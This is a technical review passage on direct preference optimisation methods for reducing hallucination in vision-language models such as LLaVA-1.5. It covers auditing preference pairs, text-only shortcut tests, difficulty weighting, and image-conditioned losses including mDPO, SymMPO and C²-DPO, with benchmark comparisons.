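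Yang and colleagues raise this objection to RLAIF-V and think it explains why the method needs so much data and several rounds. Drawing more samples helps. With eight, there is a 34% chance that at least one avoids the mistake the model makes 95% of the time. ViPSy's cue should also help by making a correct description more likely. Correction methods avoid this problem because GPT-4 can fix an error the model makes every time, provided GPT-4 notices it.

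Most of these scorers also miss omissions, because they check for false statements and don't reward answers for mentioning more of the image. HA-DPO, RLAIF-V and CHAIR-DPO all reduce coverage of the image somewhat. The table lists each method's main drawbacks for LLaVA-1.5-7B and the false statements it is most likely to miss.

| Method | Data and main costs | Errors it is likely to miss |
|---|---|---|
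| HA-DPO | 16,000 pairs from 2,000 densely annotated images; GPT-4 corrects and rewrites | anything the annotations leave out |
| RLAIF-V | four rounds of 4,000 instructions; a 34B judge; 54 hours on eight GPUs | errors in both samples; errors the judge also makes |
| CLIP-DPO | 750,000 pairs; small captioning models, a language model and CLIP | many wrong attributes and relations; details in long answers |
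| CHAIR-DPO | 70,000 pairs; two samples per question and one detector | objects outside COCO's 80 kinds; wrong colours, numbers and positions; errors in both samples |
| OPA-DPO | 4,800 items with existing reference answers; GPT-4V revisions; an extra training stage | errors GPT-4V overlooks |
| SENTINEL | 8,600 pairs; several samples per sentence and two detectors | wrong details of real objects; objects on which the detectors disagree; errors in every candidate sentence |
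| ViPSy | 7,000 pairs; eight captions, eight generated images and eight descriptions per photograph; a 72B judge | errors the judge overlooks; errors in every description; many errors that don't concern objects |

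## Checking and weighting the pairs before training

Every method of building pairs produces some bad ones. APASI can insert a mention of an object that is in the picture, GPT-4 can correct a sentence that was already right, and a model judge can rank the wrong answer first. It makes sense to compare a random sample of pairs with their images before training. The checker needs to determine whether the image supports everything in the chosen answer, whether the rejected answer contains an error, and how else the two differ.

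An audit should compare the number of real objects in each answer as well as its length. It should leave out hallucinated objects, because they inflate the rejected answer's total. Yu and colleagues balanced RLAIF-V's pairs for length, and Lee found that the trained model's captions were slightly longer than the base model's (93 words against 90) but named fewer kinds of object (2.2 against 3.2). Most of the missing kinds were hallucinations, but by Lee's error rates the number of real ones also fell, from about 2.4 to 2.0.

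### An audit of 100 pairs

Suppose a developer has 10,000 pairs of LLaVA answers ranked by a model judge and draws 100 at random. Two people look at each image and mark the false statements in both answers, without knowing which answer the judge preferred.

| Chosen answer | Rejected answer | Pairs | What to do |
|---|---|---|---|
| true | partly false | 76 | keep |
| partly false | partly false | 10 | correct the chosen answer or discard |
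| true | true | 8 | discard |
| partly false | true | 6 | swap the answers or discard |

The failure rate is 24%, but with only 100 pairs the true rate could be from about 16% to 34%. The eight pairs with two true answers still affect training, because DPO will favour one answer over the other. The model can learn only style or how much to mention from these pairs.

The developer then compares length and real objects in the 76 sound pairs, treating lengths within 10% of each other as similar.

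| Chosen answer is | Fewer real objects | Same number | More real objects | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| shorter | 30 | 18 | 4 | 52 |
| similar in length | 4 | 8 | 2 | 14 |
| longer | 1 | 3 | 6 | 10 |

A model that always preferred the shorter answer would be right on 52 of the 62 pairs with a clear length difference, or 84%, without using the images. To remove this cue, the developer keeps equal numbers of pairs from opposite cells. Six pairs have a longer chosen answer that names more real objects, so the developer keeps only six of the 30 whose chosen answer is shorter and names fewer. Doing the same for the other cells leaves 32 pairs. Among these, the chosen answer is shorter in ten and longer in ten, and it names fewer real objects in nine and more in nine.

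That throws away 44 sound pairs. Weighting achieves the same balance without discarding any, by counting each of the 30 pairs as 0.2 (6/30). Either way, the developer has to apply the rule to all 10,000 pairs, using software to count the objects. The label errors are harder to deal with because nobody has looked at the other 9,900 images. The developer can at least use the sample to see where errors cluster, for instance in questions about counting.

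Building balanced pairs in the first place may be easier. *HII-DPO* (2026) pairs two of the model's own answers that are identical until one sentence, where the chosen answer continues accurately and the rejected one names an object that is not in the image. This removes most differences in style, although the two sentences can still differ in length.

### A test with the image removed

A text-only classifier can help find differences between chosen and rejected answers that people didn't think to count. The developer trains it on the question and the two answers, without the image, and measures how often it picks the chosen answer in new pairs, which should use different images from the training pairs. If the classifier does much better than 50%, the vision-language model can also reduce its preference loss using the text alone.

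In *The Devil Is in the Details*, Li, Wen and colleagues (2025) ran this test on three datasets. They trained InternVL2-8B as a reward model, once with the images and once without.

| Dataset | Accuracy with images | Accuracy without images | Pairs with a longer chosen answer |
|---|---|---|---|
| POVID | 100.0% | 99.5% | 31.5% |
| VLFeedback | 87.1% | 85.4% | 59.8% |
| RLHF-V | 87.0% | 85.5% | 67.8% |

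The images added less than two points on any of them. POVID's result is the least surprising, because the errors GPT-4V inserted often added descriptive details that the question had not asked for. The model could learn to reject such details whether or not they were true. RLHF-V's result is more troubling, because its corrections were supposed to leave the style unchanged. Length explains only a small part of the text-only models' accuracy, which fell slightly when Li and colleagues balanced the test pairs by length.

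A high score shows that the text contains a usable cue, but not that a model trained with the image relies on it. *Auditing Failure Attribution* (2026) makes this point about tests of this kind. The developer can test for reliance by changing the cue and leaving the error alone. For example, if the chosen answer is usually shorter, the developer could add a true sentence to it and see whether the trained model still prefers it.

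Li and colleagues found some evidence that their models relied on text. Reward models trained with images still scored 82.5% to 98.8% when the images were missing at test time. The model trained on POVID got only 47.8% of RLHF-V's pairs right, slightly worse than guessing. Across all tests on unfamiliar datasets, accuracy averaged 39.5 points lower on pairs that the text-only model got wrong than on pairs it got right. Some of those pairs may simply be harder or mislabelled, but a gap that large is hard to explain without a shared shortcut. These were separate reward models, so the experiment doesn't measure how much a model trained with DPO would use the same cues. The risk is still real, because DPO uses the same kind of comparison loss.

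A low score is even easier to misread. Feng, Wallace and Boyd-Graber (2019) showed this in *Misleading Failures of Partial-input Baselines* using SNLI, a dataset for testing whether a model can tell if a second sentence follows from the first, contradicts it or does neither. They made three copies of each second sentence, gave each copy a different label, and replaced the first sentence with the name of that label. A model given only the second sentence could then do no better than chance, even though a model given both could score perfectly by reading the label.

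Preference pairs could contain a similar pattern. If the chosen answers mostly name large objects in the foreground and the rejected ones name small objects at the edge, a model given the image could learn to ignore small objects, whether or not they are present. A text-only classifier might not detect this pattern. The test also doesn't detect wrong labels. If a developer assigned the labels at random, the classifier would score 50% and the dataset would pass.

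### Validating 8,386 pairs with model judges

Human checking doesn't scale to a whole dataset, so Alqahtani, Alharthi and Behzad (2026) used model judges in their November study, *Beyond Seeing*. They took 8,386 pairs released with an earlier method, HSA-DPO. The rejected answers contain hallucinations, and the chosen ones are rewrites meant to remove them.

Gemini-2.5-Flash-Lite and GPT-4o-mini each judged every pair by looking at the image and both answers. They were instructed to approve a pair if the rewrite was clearly better supported by the image, kept the essential correct content and added no important hallucination. A pair passed if either model approved it. The judges rejected 568 pairs (6.8%). When the prompt also included two text-only worked examples, they rejected 1,254 (15.0%) of the same pairs. Because the rejection rate changed so much with the prompt, neither figure is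 a reliable estimate of how many pairs were bad.

Accepting a pair when either judge approves it is lenient. If each judge independently approved a fifth of the bad pairs, 36% of them would be accepted. Requiring both approvals would cut that to 4%, but would also reject more good pairs. The judges were also told which answer was the chosen one and which hallucinations the dataset had marked in the other, which may have made them more likely to approve. They are also biased towards certain styles.

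LLaVA-1.5-7B, the model to be trained, then used the judges' reasons to rewrite the chosen answers in the rejected pairs. A third judge, GPT-4.1-mini, checked the rewritten answers against the same criteria. It approved 244 of 473 in the version without examples and 746 of 1,063 in the version with examples. Rejected pairs without an approved rewrite were discarded.

| Training of LLaVA-1.5-7B | Pairs | Object HalBench, answers with a false object | AMBER, answers with a false object | AMBER Cover |
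|---|---|---|---|---|
| none | – | 53.0% | 35.9% | 51.7% |
| DPO, unchecked pairs | 8,386 | 37.7% | 25.2% | 49.9% |
| HSA-DPO, unchecked pairs | 8,386 | 38.0% | 25.1% | 50.0% |
| checked without examples | 8,062 | 36.0% | 25.5% | 49.6% |
| checked with two examples | 7,874 | 40.3% | 26.9% | 50.4% |

Training helped a great deal, but checking the pairs made almost no difference. The best result on Object HalBench beats ordinary DPO by about five answers out of 300, and the version with the most repairs did worst. Each row comes from a single training run, so these differences could easily be due to chance.

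The two checked versions also used a different loss, which demands a larger margin when the rejected answer has more serious errors:

$$\mathcal{L} = -\log\sigma\big(\beta\,[\Delta - \lambda \bar S]\big)$$

$\Delta$ is the gap between the two log-ratios in the DPO loss, and $\bar S$ is the error's severity on a scale from 0 to 1. With $\beta = 0.1$ and $\lambda = 0.5$, even the worst error shifts the scaled margin by only 0.05, which is too little to explain much of any gain or loss in performance.

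Label errors do matter, since label accuracy made a large difference in the RLAIF-V experiments. Alqahtani and colleagues probably started with pairs that were mostly sound and changed or removed only 7% to 15% of them. They had no human audit to check whether the judges had picked the right ones.

A filter that takes much less computation uses only the model's own probabilities. In *P²-DPO*, Zhang, Li and colleagues (2026) removed pairs if either answer was not fluent or if the gap between the two answers' log-probabilities was unusually large in either direction. The filter removed 287 of about 5,700 pairs. To check it, they used Qwen3-Max to compare every pair with good and bad human answers to the same question, without being shown which answer was labelled as chosen. Qwen3-Max found 510 invalid pairs, including 236 of the 287. Removing 287 pairs at random would have caught about 26 invalid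 ones, so the filter does find bad pairs, but it missed more than half of them.

### DA-DPO: giving easy pairs less influence

Correct pairs are not all equally useful. A rejected answer that puts an elephant in a kitchen teaches the model little about telling a cup from a jar. In *DA-DPO*, Qiu, Ning and colleagues (2026) argue that easy pairs dominate ordinary DPO and cause overfitting. They held out a tenth of BPO's 180,000 pairs and sorted them by estimated difficulty. During training, DPO's implied rewards rose more for the easiest quarter than for the hardest. Easy pairs should improve faster anyway, so this alone doesn't prove overfitting. A stronger sign is that the published BPO model scored 57.8% on SEED-Bench, a multiple-choice test of general image understanding, compared with 66.1% for LLaVA-1.5-7B before preference training.

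DA-DPO estimates difficulty from two gaps. The first, $g_C$, is how much more closely CLIP matches the chosen answer to the image than the rejected one. The second, $g_M$, is the chosen answer's log-probability minus the rejected answer's, according to LLaVA-1.5-7B. A large gap means an easy pair. Each gap becomes a number between 0 and 1:

$$\hat g = \Phi\!\left(\frac{g-\mu}{s}\right)$$

where $\mu$ and $s$ are the mean and standard deviation over the dataset and $\Phi$ is the cumulative normal distribution. The two numbers then combine into a multiplier for the pair:

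$$\hat\beta = 1 + w\,\hat g_C + (1-w)\,\hat g_M, \qquad \mathcal{L} = -\log\sigma\big(\hat\beta\,\beta\,\Delta\big)$$

The weight $w$ depends on how often each scorer rates the chosen answer higher, and is 0.53 for BPO. A pair one standard deviation above average on both gaps gets a multiplier of 1.84, and a pair one standard deviation below gets 1.16.

The easy pair has the larger multiplier. The gradient is proportional to $\hat\beta\,\sigma(-\hat\beta\beta\Delta)$, so the easy pair has more influence at the start of training, at 0.92 against 0.58. The order reverses once $\beta\Delta$ passes about 0.9, and at $\beta\Delta = 2$ the hard pair has more than twice the influence, at 0.10 against 0.05. DA-DPO therefore makes the model stop learning from easy pairs sooner, rather than reducing their influence from the beginning.

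The multiplier also averages about 1.5, so the $\beta = 0.2$ that Qiu and colleagues used for DA-DPO was effectively about 0.3. Their main comparison used DPO with $\beta = 0.1$. They also report DPO with $\beta = 0.3$, which is a fairer comparison.

| LLaVA-1.5-7B | AMBER, answers with a false object | Object HalBench, answers with a false object | SEED-Bench accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| base model | 36.4% | 54.7% | 66.1% |
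| DPO, $\beta = 0.1$ | 35.7% | 43.3% | 57.8% |
| DPO, $\beta = 0.3$ | 29.4% | 45.3% | 54.7% |
| DA-DPO, $\beta = 0.2$ | 28.0% | 39.7% | 64.8% |

The larger $\beta$ accounts for most of the improvement on AMBER, but not for the gains on Object HalBench and SEED-Bench. The SEED-Bench gain is the strongest evidence for DA-DPO. Deleting the easiest pairs worked less well overall. Removing the easiest 10% or 25% gave Object HalBench rates of 39.0% and 38.3%, about as good as DA-DPO's, but SEED-Bench accuracy fell to around 51%.

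DA-DPO's advantage over DPO varied with the data and the model. With 10,000 VLFeedback pairs, its hallucination rate on Object HalBench was 48.3%, compared with 49.0% for DPO. With LLaVA-RLHF's human comparisons, the rates were 48.0% and 58.3%. For LLaVA-OneVision-7B, a newer model, DPO on BPO's pairs lowered the rate from 41.3% to 34.3%, and DA-DPO lowered it to 28.0%. Scoring all of BPO's pairs took about 41 hours on one GPU, nearly all of it spent computing LLaVA's probabilities.

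### Hard pairs and wrong labels

A small gap between the two answers' scores can mean that the pair is hard or that its label is wrong. In one test, CLIP scored the chosen answer higher in 77% of BPO's pairs. In the other 23%, which make up nearly all of the "hardest" quarter, it scored the rejected answer at least as high, so either CLIP's scores or the labels were wrong for those pairs.

Qiu and colleagues trained a separate model on each quarter of the data. When they sorted the pairs by CLIP's gap, the Object HalBench rate rose from 41.3% for the hardest quarter through 43.0% and 51.0% to 52.7% for the easiest. The hardest pairs were more useful than the easy ones, so most of them must have been correct. Sorting by LLaVA's probabilities gave no such trend. The second-hardest quarter did best, at 42.3%, compared with 46.7% for the hardest. Qiu and colleagues suggest that the hardest quarter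 contains more pairs in which the "rejected" answer is right. It would be safer to check a sample of the hardest pairs against their images before giving them more weight.

Li and colleagues weight pairs by how much they seem to require the image. They train a text-only reward model alongside the main one and multiply each pair's loss by

$$\frac{\mathcal{L}_{\text{text}}}{\mathcal{L}_{\text{text}} + \mathcal{L}_{\text{full}}}$$

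If the text-only model has a loss of 0.1 on a pair and the full model 0.4, the weight is 0.2. If the losses are 1.5 and 0.5, the image is clearly helping and the weight is 0.75. A mislabelled pair should give both models a high loss, so its weight should stay near 0.5, which offers some protection that DA-DPO lacks. Li and colleagues applied this weighting to reward models, not to DPO. Average accuracy on unfamiliar datasets rose from 68.1% to 78.5%, while accuracy on the training datasets' own test pairs fell from 91.4% to 90.2%.

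## Making the training loss depend on the image

Even a well-checked set of pairs can teach a model little about images if it can reduce the loss using the text alone. To test this, Wang and colleagues, who developed mDPO, trained one version of Bunny-3B, a small vision-language model, on 10,000 VLFeedback pairs whose questions came from LLaVA's instruction data, and another on the same pairs with every image removed. The version trained without images scored about the same on MMHal-Bench, or even slightly higher.

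This experiment shows only that images added nothing to a small gain, since training with them had raised Bunny's score from 2.11 to 2.28 out of 6. The choice of data also matters. A text-only reward model does well on VLFeedback's pairs, so a model can learn a lot from them without using the images. Still, nothing in the DPO loss prevents a model from learning this way.

### Why the loss permits this

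The log-probability of an answer $y$ to question $q$ about image $v$ splits into two parts:

$$\log \pi(y \mid v,q) = \log \pi(y \mid q) + \log \frac{\pi(y \mid v,q)}{\pi(y \mid q)}$$

The first part is how probable the answer is from the question alone. The second is how much the image raises or lowers that. Let $T$ be the amount by which training widens the gap between the chosen and rejected answers in the first part, and $I$ the amount by which it widens the gap in the second. The DPO loss is then

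$$\mathcal{L} = -\log \sigma\big(\beta\,(T + I)\big)$$

and only the sum matters. With $\beta = 0.1$, the loss is 0.437 if $T = 6$ and $I = 0$, and it is also 0.437 if $T = 0$ and $I = 6$. In the kitchen example, the model could learn to avoid phrases such as "bright, cosy kitchen", which adds to $T$, or to mention honey only when it is visible, which adds to $I$. *Contamination, Prior, or Evidence?* (2026) makes the same point about models that read pathology slides: the question alone can separate the two answers, so the loss can fall without the model reading the tissue.

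Xie, Li and colleagues (2024), in *V-DPO*, measured how much of DPO's effect on LLaVA-1.5-7B comes from text alone by replacing the image features with zeros. After DPO, the accurate answer's lead over the hallucinated one had grown by 18.54 in log-probability with the image and by 7.58 without it. About two fifths of the change would have appeared without the image, but most of it depended on the image. DPO can underuse the image, and the extent probably depends on the preference pairs.

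Zhang and colleagues give another reason to expect the model to neglect the image. For the parameters that mainly process the image, the DPO gradient is the difference between the chosen answer's gradient and the rejected one's. They argue that these two gradients largely cancel when both answers depend on the image to a similar degree. This doesn't follow in general. "A black car" and "a white car" depend on the image equally, but a picture of a black car should make the first more likely and the second less likely, so their gradients can point in different directions.

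Some neglect of the image exists before preference training begins. In *Symmetrical Visual Contrastive Optimization*, Wu, Sun and colleagues (2025) gave a base model 1,000 captions, each paired in turn with a matching image, a contradicting image and no image. On average, the captions were most probable with no image and least probable with the matching one. Captions may be less probable with an image than without one because an image leads the model to expect a longer, more conversational answer. But that doesn't explain why they were less probable with the matching image than with the contradicting one.

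One remedy keeps the DPO loss and changes the rejected answer. *Towards Harmless Multimodal Assistants with Blind Preference Optimization* (2025) and *BTS* (2026) both have the model answer without the image and use this blind answer as the rejected one. *BTS* drops the pair if the blind answer equals or contains the reference answer. Blind answers are what the text alone makes probable, so training against them should weaken the model's habit of ignoring the image. However, both answers still share the same image in the loss, so the model can reduce the loss by learning any consistent difference in style between them.

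### The same answer under two images

The first of mDPO's two additions is a comparison in which the text can't help. It keeps the chosen answer $y_w$ and changes the image:

$$\mathcal{L}_{\text{image}} = -\log \sigma\!\left(\beta \log \frac{\pi(y_w \mid v,q)}{\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(y_w \mid v,q)} - \beta \log \frac{\pi(y_w \mid v',q)}{\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(y_w \mid v',q)}\right)$$

Here $v'$ is the rejected image, which mDPO makes by taking a random crop of less than 20% of the original. (Other methods add noise, edit the picture or find a similar one.)

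Both sides of the pair have the same answer, so its text-only part cancels and $T$ is zero. If training changes the answer's log-probability by the same amount under both images, the margin is zero and the loss stays at $\log 2$, or 0.693. Suppose instead that the log-probability of "A woman is slicing bread" rises by 2 with the whole kitchen photograph and falls by 3 with a crop that shows only a corner of the counter. The margin is then 0.5 and the loss drops to 0.474.

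The loss now depends on the image, but not necessarily on the relevant part of it. Wu and colleagues object that a model can learn to recognise damaged images and assign a low probability to every detailed answer about them. It would then reduce the loss without detecting whether anyone is slicing bread.

### When both answers lose probability

The second addition addresses a weakness that also led to mixed preference optimisation. Wang and colleagues noticed that chosen answers often became less probable during DPO. The loss is the same whether the chosen answer's log-probability falls by 2 and the rejected answer's falls by 8, or the chosen answer's rises by 2 and the rejected answer's falls by 4. But in the first case, the chosen answer ends up only about a seventh as probable as before.

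The lost probability has to go to other answers, which may be worse. *Unintentional Unalignment* (2024) studied this effect, which it calls likelihood displacement, in language models without images. It occurred even when the training data was a single prompt with one-token answers. When the chosen and rejected answers were similar in meaning, the tokens that gained the most probability were often opposite in meaning to the chosen one. *DPO-Shift* (2025) found that both answers also lost probability on test data, and it too identifies similarity between the answers as an important cause.

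That condition is worrying because many methods in this field deliberately make the two answers alike. The fall isn't always harmful, though, since the probability may move to other accurate wordings. *Understanding the Impact of Sampling Quality in Direct Preference Optimization* (2025) gives a theoretical account in which a training step raises an answer's probability if the answer's true chance of winning a comparison is higher than the chance implied by the model's current rewards, and lowers it if the true chance is lower.

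mDPO's remedy is an anchor, a term that looks at the chosen answer alone:

$$\mathcal{L}_{\text{anchor}} = -\log \sigma\!\left(\beta \log \frac{\pi(y_w \mid v,q)}{\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(y_w \mid v,q)} - \delta\right)$$

With $\delta = 0$, the default, the anchor loss is 0.693 at the start of training. It rises to 0.798 if the chosen answer's log-probability falls by 2 and drops to 0.598 if that log-probability rises by 2, so the two cases that DPO treats alike now have different losses. The full mDPO loss is the unweighted sum of the DPO, image and anchor terms.

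The anchor steadily pushes the chosen answer's reward towards positive values, though Wang and colleagues describe it as forcing the reward to be positive. The weight on the anchor's gradient is 0.55 when the chosen answer's log-probability has fallen by 2 and still 0.45 when it has risen by 2. In this range the anchor behaves much like ordinary training on the chosen answer, and it also makes any mistake in that answer more probable.

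### What mDPO achieved

Wang and colleagues trained Bunny and LLaVA-1.5-7B on the same 10,000 pairs with each loss.

| Model | Training | Object HalBench CHAIRs (answers with a false object) | AMBER, answers with a false object | AMBER Cover | MMHal-Bench score |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Bunny-3B | none | 43.0% | 64.9% | 75.6% | 2.11 |
| | DPO | 44.3% | 58.9% | 74.1% | 2.28 |
| | mDPO | 27.0% | 37.7% | 67.4% | 2.96 |
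| LLaVA-1.5-7B | none | 54.7% | 34.7% | 51.8% | 2.19 |
| | DPO | 49.0% | 34.5% | 55.1% | 2.14 |
| | mDPO | 35.7% | 24.5% | 52.4% | 2.39 |

DPO had no clear effect on Bunny's CHAIRs, while mDPO cut it by more than a third. Bunny's coverage on AMBER also fell, from 75.6% to 67.4%, so part of the improvement may come from mentioning fewer objects. LLaVA's coverage hardly changed from the base model's, which suggests that the loss can work without lowering coverage.

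The improvement on MMHal-Bench was uneven across its eight question types. About half of mDPO's lead over DPO came from questions about something that isn't in the picture, where Bunny's score rose from 1.50 to 4.17. On questions about attributes, the base model scored 3.92, DPO 3.25 and mDPO 3.08. Each type has only about a dozen questions, so the smaller differences mean little. Domain experts who compared Bunny's answers to the benchmark questions judged the mDPO version as good as or better than the DPO version in 89% of cases.

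Removing one addition at a time shows that the image comparison lowered Bunny's CHAIRs more than the anchor did. CHAIRs was 44.3% with DPO, 40.3% with the anchor alone, 34.3% with the image comparison alone, and 27.0% with both. Further anchors didn't help. Pushing the rejected answer's reward below zero as well gave 29.3%, and doing the same for the rejected image gave 34.7%.

The preference pairs can matter more than the loss, though. Training LLaVA-1.5-7B with ordinary DPO on SENTINEL's on-policy pairs reduced its hallucination rate on Object HalBench to 4.3%, compared with 35.7% for mDPO.

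### A bonus for using the image

Xie and colleagues took a different approach and changed the objective from which DPO follows. Their method, V-DPO, adds a bonus for answers whose probabilities change when the image is present:

$$\max_{\pi}\; \mathbb{E}\,[r(v,q,y)] - \beta\,\mathrm{KL}[\pi(y \mid v,q)\,\|\,\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(y \mid v,q)] + \alpha\,\mathrm{KL}[\pi(y \mid v,q)\,\|\,\pi(y \mid q)]$$

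The last term is a bonus, scaled by $\alpha$, that grows as the model's answers with the image diverge from its answers without it. The bonus doesn't depend on whether the image improves the answer, so the preference pairs have to supply that information.

V-DPO's gains over DPO were modest. Xie and colleagues trained LLaVA-1.5-7B on 5,000 synthetic pairs, some contrasting answers and some contrasting images. The share of AMBER answers with a false object fell from 36.4% before training to 33.6% with DPO and 30.8% with V-DPO. With RLHF-V's human corrections, both losses gave 27.3%. V-DPO did change the model's preferences as intended, reducing the text-only shift in the log-probability gap from 7.58 to 6.35 and slightly increasing the shift with the image.

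### Do the normalising terms matter?

mDPO's image comparison looks like DPO, but it doesn't follow from the same derivation. Liu, Song and colleagues (2025), in *Mitigating Hallucination Through Theory-Consistent Symmetric Multimodal Preference Optimization*, point to the normalising term $Z$. It drops out of DPO only because both answers have the same image and question. With two images, something is left over:

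$$c = \beta \log Z(v,q) - \beta \log Z(v',q)$$

The derivation gives a loss of $-\log \sigma(u + c)$, where $u$ is the margin that mDPO computes, but mDPO uses $-\log \sigma(u)$. Like $Z$, $c$ is impossible to compute in practice.

Liu and colleagues also show that leaving out $c$ changes the size of each pair's gradient but not its direction, because $c$ doesn't depend on the parameters of the model in training. At $u = 0.6$, mDPO gives a pair a weight of 0.354. The correct weight would be 0.168 if $c$ were 1 and 0.599 if $c$ were −1. mDPO may therefore give some pairs too much weight and others too little, but it still raises the answer's probability with the original image relative to its probability with the crop.

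One could also answer the objection by redefining the reward. Subtracting $\beta \log Z(v,q)$ from every reward for a given image and question changes neither the comparisons between answers nor the best model. With this shifted reward, $c$ is zero and mDPO's loss is exact. The derivation gives no reason to think that judgements about images would follow the shifted reward, but mDPO never collected such judgements. It assumes that an answer fits the original image better than a small crop of it, which is usually true.

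Deng, Zou and colleagues (2026) raise the same objection in *Learning from Fine-Grained Visual Discrepancies* and try to measure how much the problem affects performance. Training on image comparisons alone gave an average benchmark score 1.97 points lower than ordinary DPO when the rejected images came from an image generator, and 0.56 points lower when they were careful edits of the originals. Besides the missing term, the two losses differ in whether they compare images or answers, so the gap can't be attributed to $c$.

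### SymMPO: two images with an answer each

Liu and colleagues avoid the problem by giving the second image an answer of its own. Their method, SymMPO, pairs each image $v$ with a similar one $v'$ from the dataset and obtains a good answer for each, $y$ and $y'$. Each answer is chosen with its own image and rejected with the other. Writing $r$ for $\beta$ times the log-ratio, the loss is

$$\mathcal{L}_{\text{pair}} = -\log\sigma\big(r(v,y) - r(v,y')\big) - \log\sigma\big(r(v',y') - r(v',y)\big)$$

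Both differences compare two answers to one image, so the normalising terms cancel in each.

The symmetry also removes the advantage of text-only cues. Suppose the first photograph shows a black car and the second a white one, and the model learns to prefer the answer "black" for both. A margin of 0.6 for "black" lowers the first term of the loss from 0.693 to 0.437 but raises the second to 1.037, so the total rises from 1.386 to 1.475. No preference that ignores the image, including a preference for a certain style, can bring the total below 1.386, because each answer is chosen once and rejected once.

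SymMPO adds three other terms: ordinary DPO on a good and a bad answer to the first image, an anchor for both chosen answers, and a small penalty if the two margins differ in size. It costs more than mDPO because every second image needs an accurate answer. Liu and colleagues kept the cost down by using open models. Qwen2.5-VL-32B captions each image. DeepSeek-V3 then sorts the claims in sampled answers by whether they agree with the caption, and rewrites these claims into a good and a bad answer.

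Wu and colleagues' S-VCO also switches the roles of two images. But it compares the probabilities of the same answer given the matching image, no image and the contradicting image, so its normalising terms don't cancel either.

### Comparisons on the same data

The best way to compare losses is to keep the data the same. Liu and colleagues trained LLaVA-1.5-7B with each of three losses, using data from the same 21,400 images and questions.

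| Training | Object HalBench, answers with a false object | Object HalBench, false mentions | MMHal-Bench, answers with a hallucination | AMBER, accuracy on yes-or-no questions |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| none | 56.5% | 27.9% | 56.2% | 71.8% |
| DPO | 12.9% | 8.8% | 49.0% | 71.3% |
| mDPO | 19.9% | 10.1% | 50.0% | 80.6% |
| SymMPO | 19.5% | 9.7% | 42.7% | 82.6% |

The two losses that use a second image were clearly better than DPO on yes-or-no questions. Plain DPO did better on detailed descriptions, and did so again on the 13-billion-parameter model, scoring 15.4% against 20.9% for mDPO and 20.4% for SymMPO (lower is better). Liu and colleagues attribute this to noise in their pairs, which were built from captions that leave out fine detail. This explains the result only partly, because DPO's pairs came from the same captions.

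The second column suggests another possibility, which is that DPO's descriptions may name fewer objects, giving each answer fewer chances to be wrong. DPO had about a third fewer answers with a false object than SymMPO, but its share of false mentions was only a tenth lower. Without coverage scores, this explanation remains a guess.

SymMPO's lead over mDPO is small. On MMHal-Bench, the gap is seven questions out of 96. One ablation also suggests that chance has a large effect on this benchmark. Removing the penalty on unequal margins, which has a weight of only 0.0001, raised the hallucination rate from 42.7% to 54.2%, more than removing the symmetric comparison itself, which raised it to 50.0%.

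Deng and colleagues compared more losses on two models newer than LLaVA-1.5, using the same generated images for every method. The scores are averages over five benchmarks of visual understanding and don't measure hallucination in long descriptions.

| Training | LLaVA-NeXT-Interleave-7B | LLaVA-OneVision-7B |
|---|---|---|
| none | 59.14 | 62.46 |
| DPO | 60.32 | 64.97 |
| V-DPO | 60.15 | 65.08 |
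| S-VCO | 60.81 | 66.00 |
| mDPO | 61.64 | 65.70 |
| SymMPO | 61.50 | 65.88 |
| IC-VCO | 62.83 | 66.26 |

mDPO and SymMPO are practically level, and they stayed within 0.2 points of each other when Deng and colleagues replaced the generated images with edited ones. (To keep the amount of labelled data equal, this version of SymMPO left out the ordinary DPO term.) If the missing normalising term did serious damage, SymMPO should have had a clear advantage.

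Deng and colleagues propose the last method in the table, IC-VCO. It puts both images into one prompt and tells the model which one to answer about. The chosen and rejected answers then have the same input, so the normalising terms cancel. Since users normally supply one image, IC-VCO also trains on single images, moving the model's preferences there closer to those it has when given both. Its lead over the next best method was 1.19 points on the first model but only 0.26 on the second.

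The evidence is stronger for the anchor than for the mathematical correction. With edited images, removing the anchor from IC-VCO lowered the average score from 63.35 to 61.15, by far the largest drop from removing any one part. Removing the anchor from SymMPO raised the hallucination rate on MMHal-Bench to 59.4%, although the score on MMStar, a general test, rose from 34.8 to 36.2.

### C²-DPO: how much does added context strengthen a preference?

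*Context Blindness in DPO* (Ko, Park and colleagues, August 2026) examines whether a model also relies on the input other than the image. It uses SENTINEL's pairs, whose input includes the accurate description written so far, which the paper calls a caption. A model that relies on the caption should prefer the accurate answer more strongly with it than without it.

Let $\Delta(x)$ be the DPO margin between the chosen and rejected answers for the full input $x$, and $\Delta(x')$ the margin after removing the caption. The contextual preference gain is

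$$\mathrm{CPG} = \Delta(x) - \Delta(x')$$

If the margin is 0.60 with the caption and 0.55 without it, the gain is 0.05. Ko and colleagues trained Qwen2-VL-2B with DPO and two of its variants, and all three produced gains close to zero. Among the models they compared, those with higher gains hallucinated less.

They call DPO "context-blind", but this measure doesn't support a claim that strong. Both margins are relative to the reference model, so the gain is exactly zero before training, however well the model uses the caption. A value near zero after training means that DPO hasn't increased the caption's influence.

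Their method, C²-DPO, trains for a larger gain directly:

$$\mathcal{L} = -\log\sigma(\Delta(x)) - \lambda_c \log\sigma\big(\Delta(x) - \Delta(x')\big) - \lambda_u \log\sigma(\Delta(x'))$$

The first term is ordinary DPO with the caption. The second rewards a larger margin with the caption than without it. The model could satisfy that term by getting worse without the caption, so the third term applies DPO without the caption too. The normalising terms cancel here because each margin compares two answers to the same input.

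| Model | Training | Object HalBench, answers with a false object | AMBER, answers with a false object |
|---|---|---|---|
| LLaVA-1.5-7B | none | 52.7% | 35.5% |
| | DPO without captions | 27.4% | 25.5% |
| | DPO with captions | 5.9% | 14.9% |
| | C²-DPO | 4.8% | 13.8% |
| Qwen2-VL-2B | none | 16.1% | 35.5% |
| | DPO without captions | 6.0% | 39.9% |
| | DPO with captions | 2.5% | 17.5% |
| | C²-DPO | 1.6% | 16.1% |

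Ko and colleagues emphasise a 36% relative reduction in Qwen2-VL's hallucination rate on Object HalBench, from 2.5% to 1.6%. With 300 answers, that is a difference of about three answers. They also chose the weights $\lambda_c$ and $\lambda_u$ on the same benchmark. With $\lambda_c = 0.1$, LLaVA's rate was 7.4%, worse than DPO with captions. Adding the captions to the training input made a much larger difference than changing the loss.

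The evidence for the new loss is stronger under less favourable conditions. When Ko and colleagues randomly masked captions during training with a probability of 0.5, the Object HalBench rate was 13.0% for DPO and 8.4% for C²-DPO. When they added the same terms to RDPO, a variant of DPO that adjusts for answer length, the AMBER rate fell from 38.7% to 29.0%.

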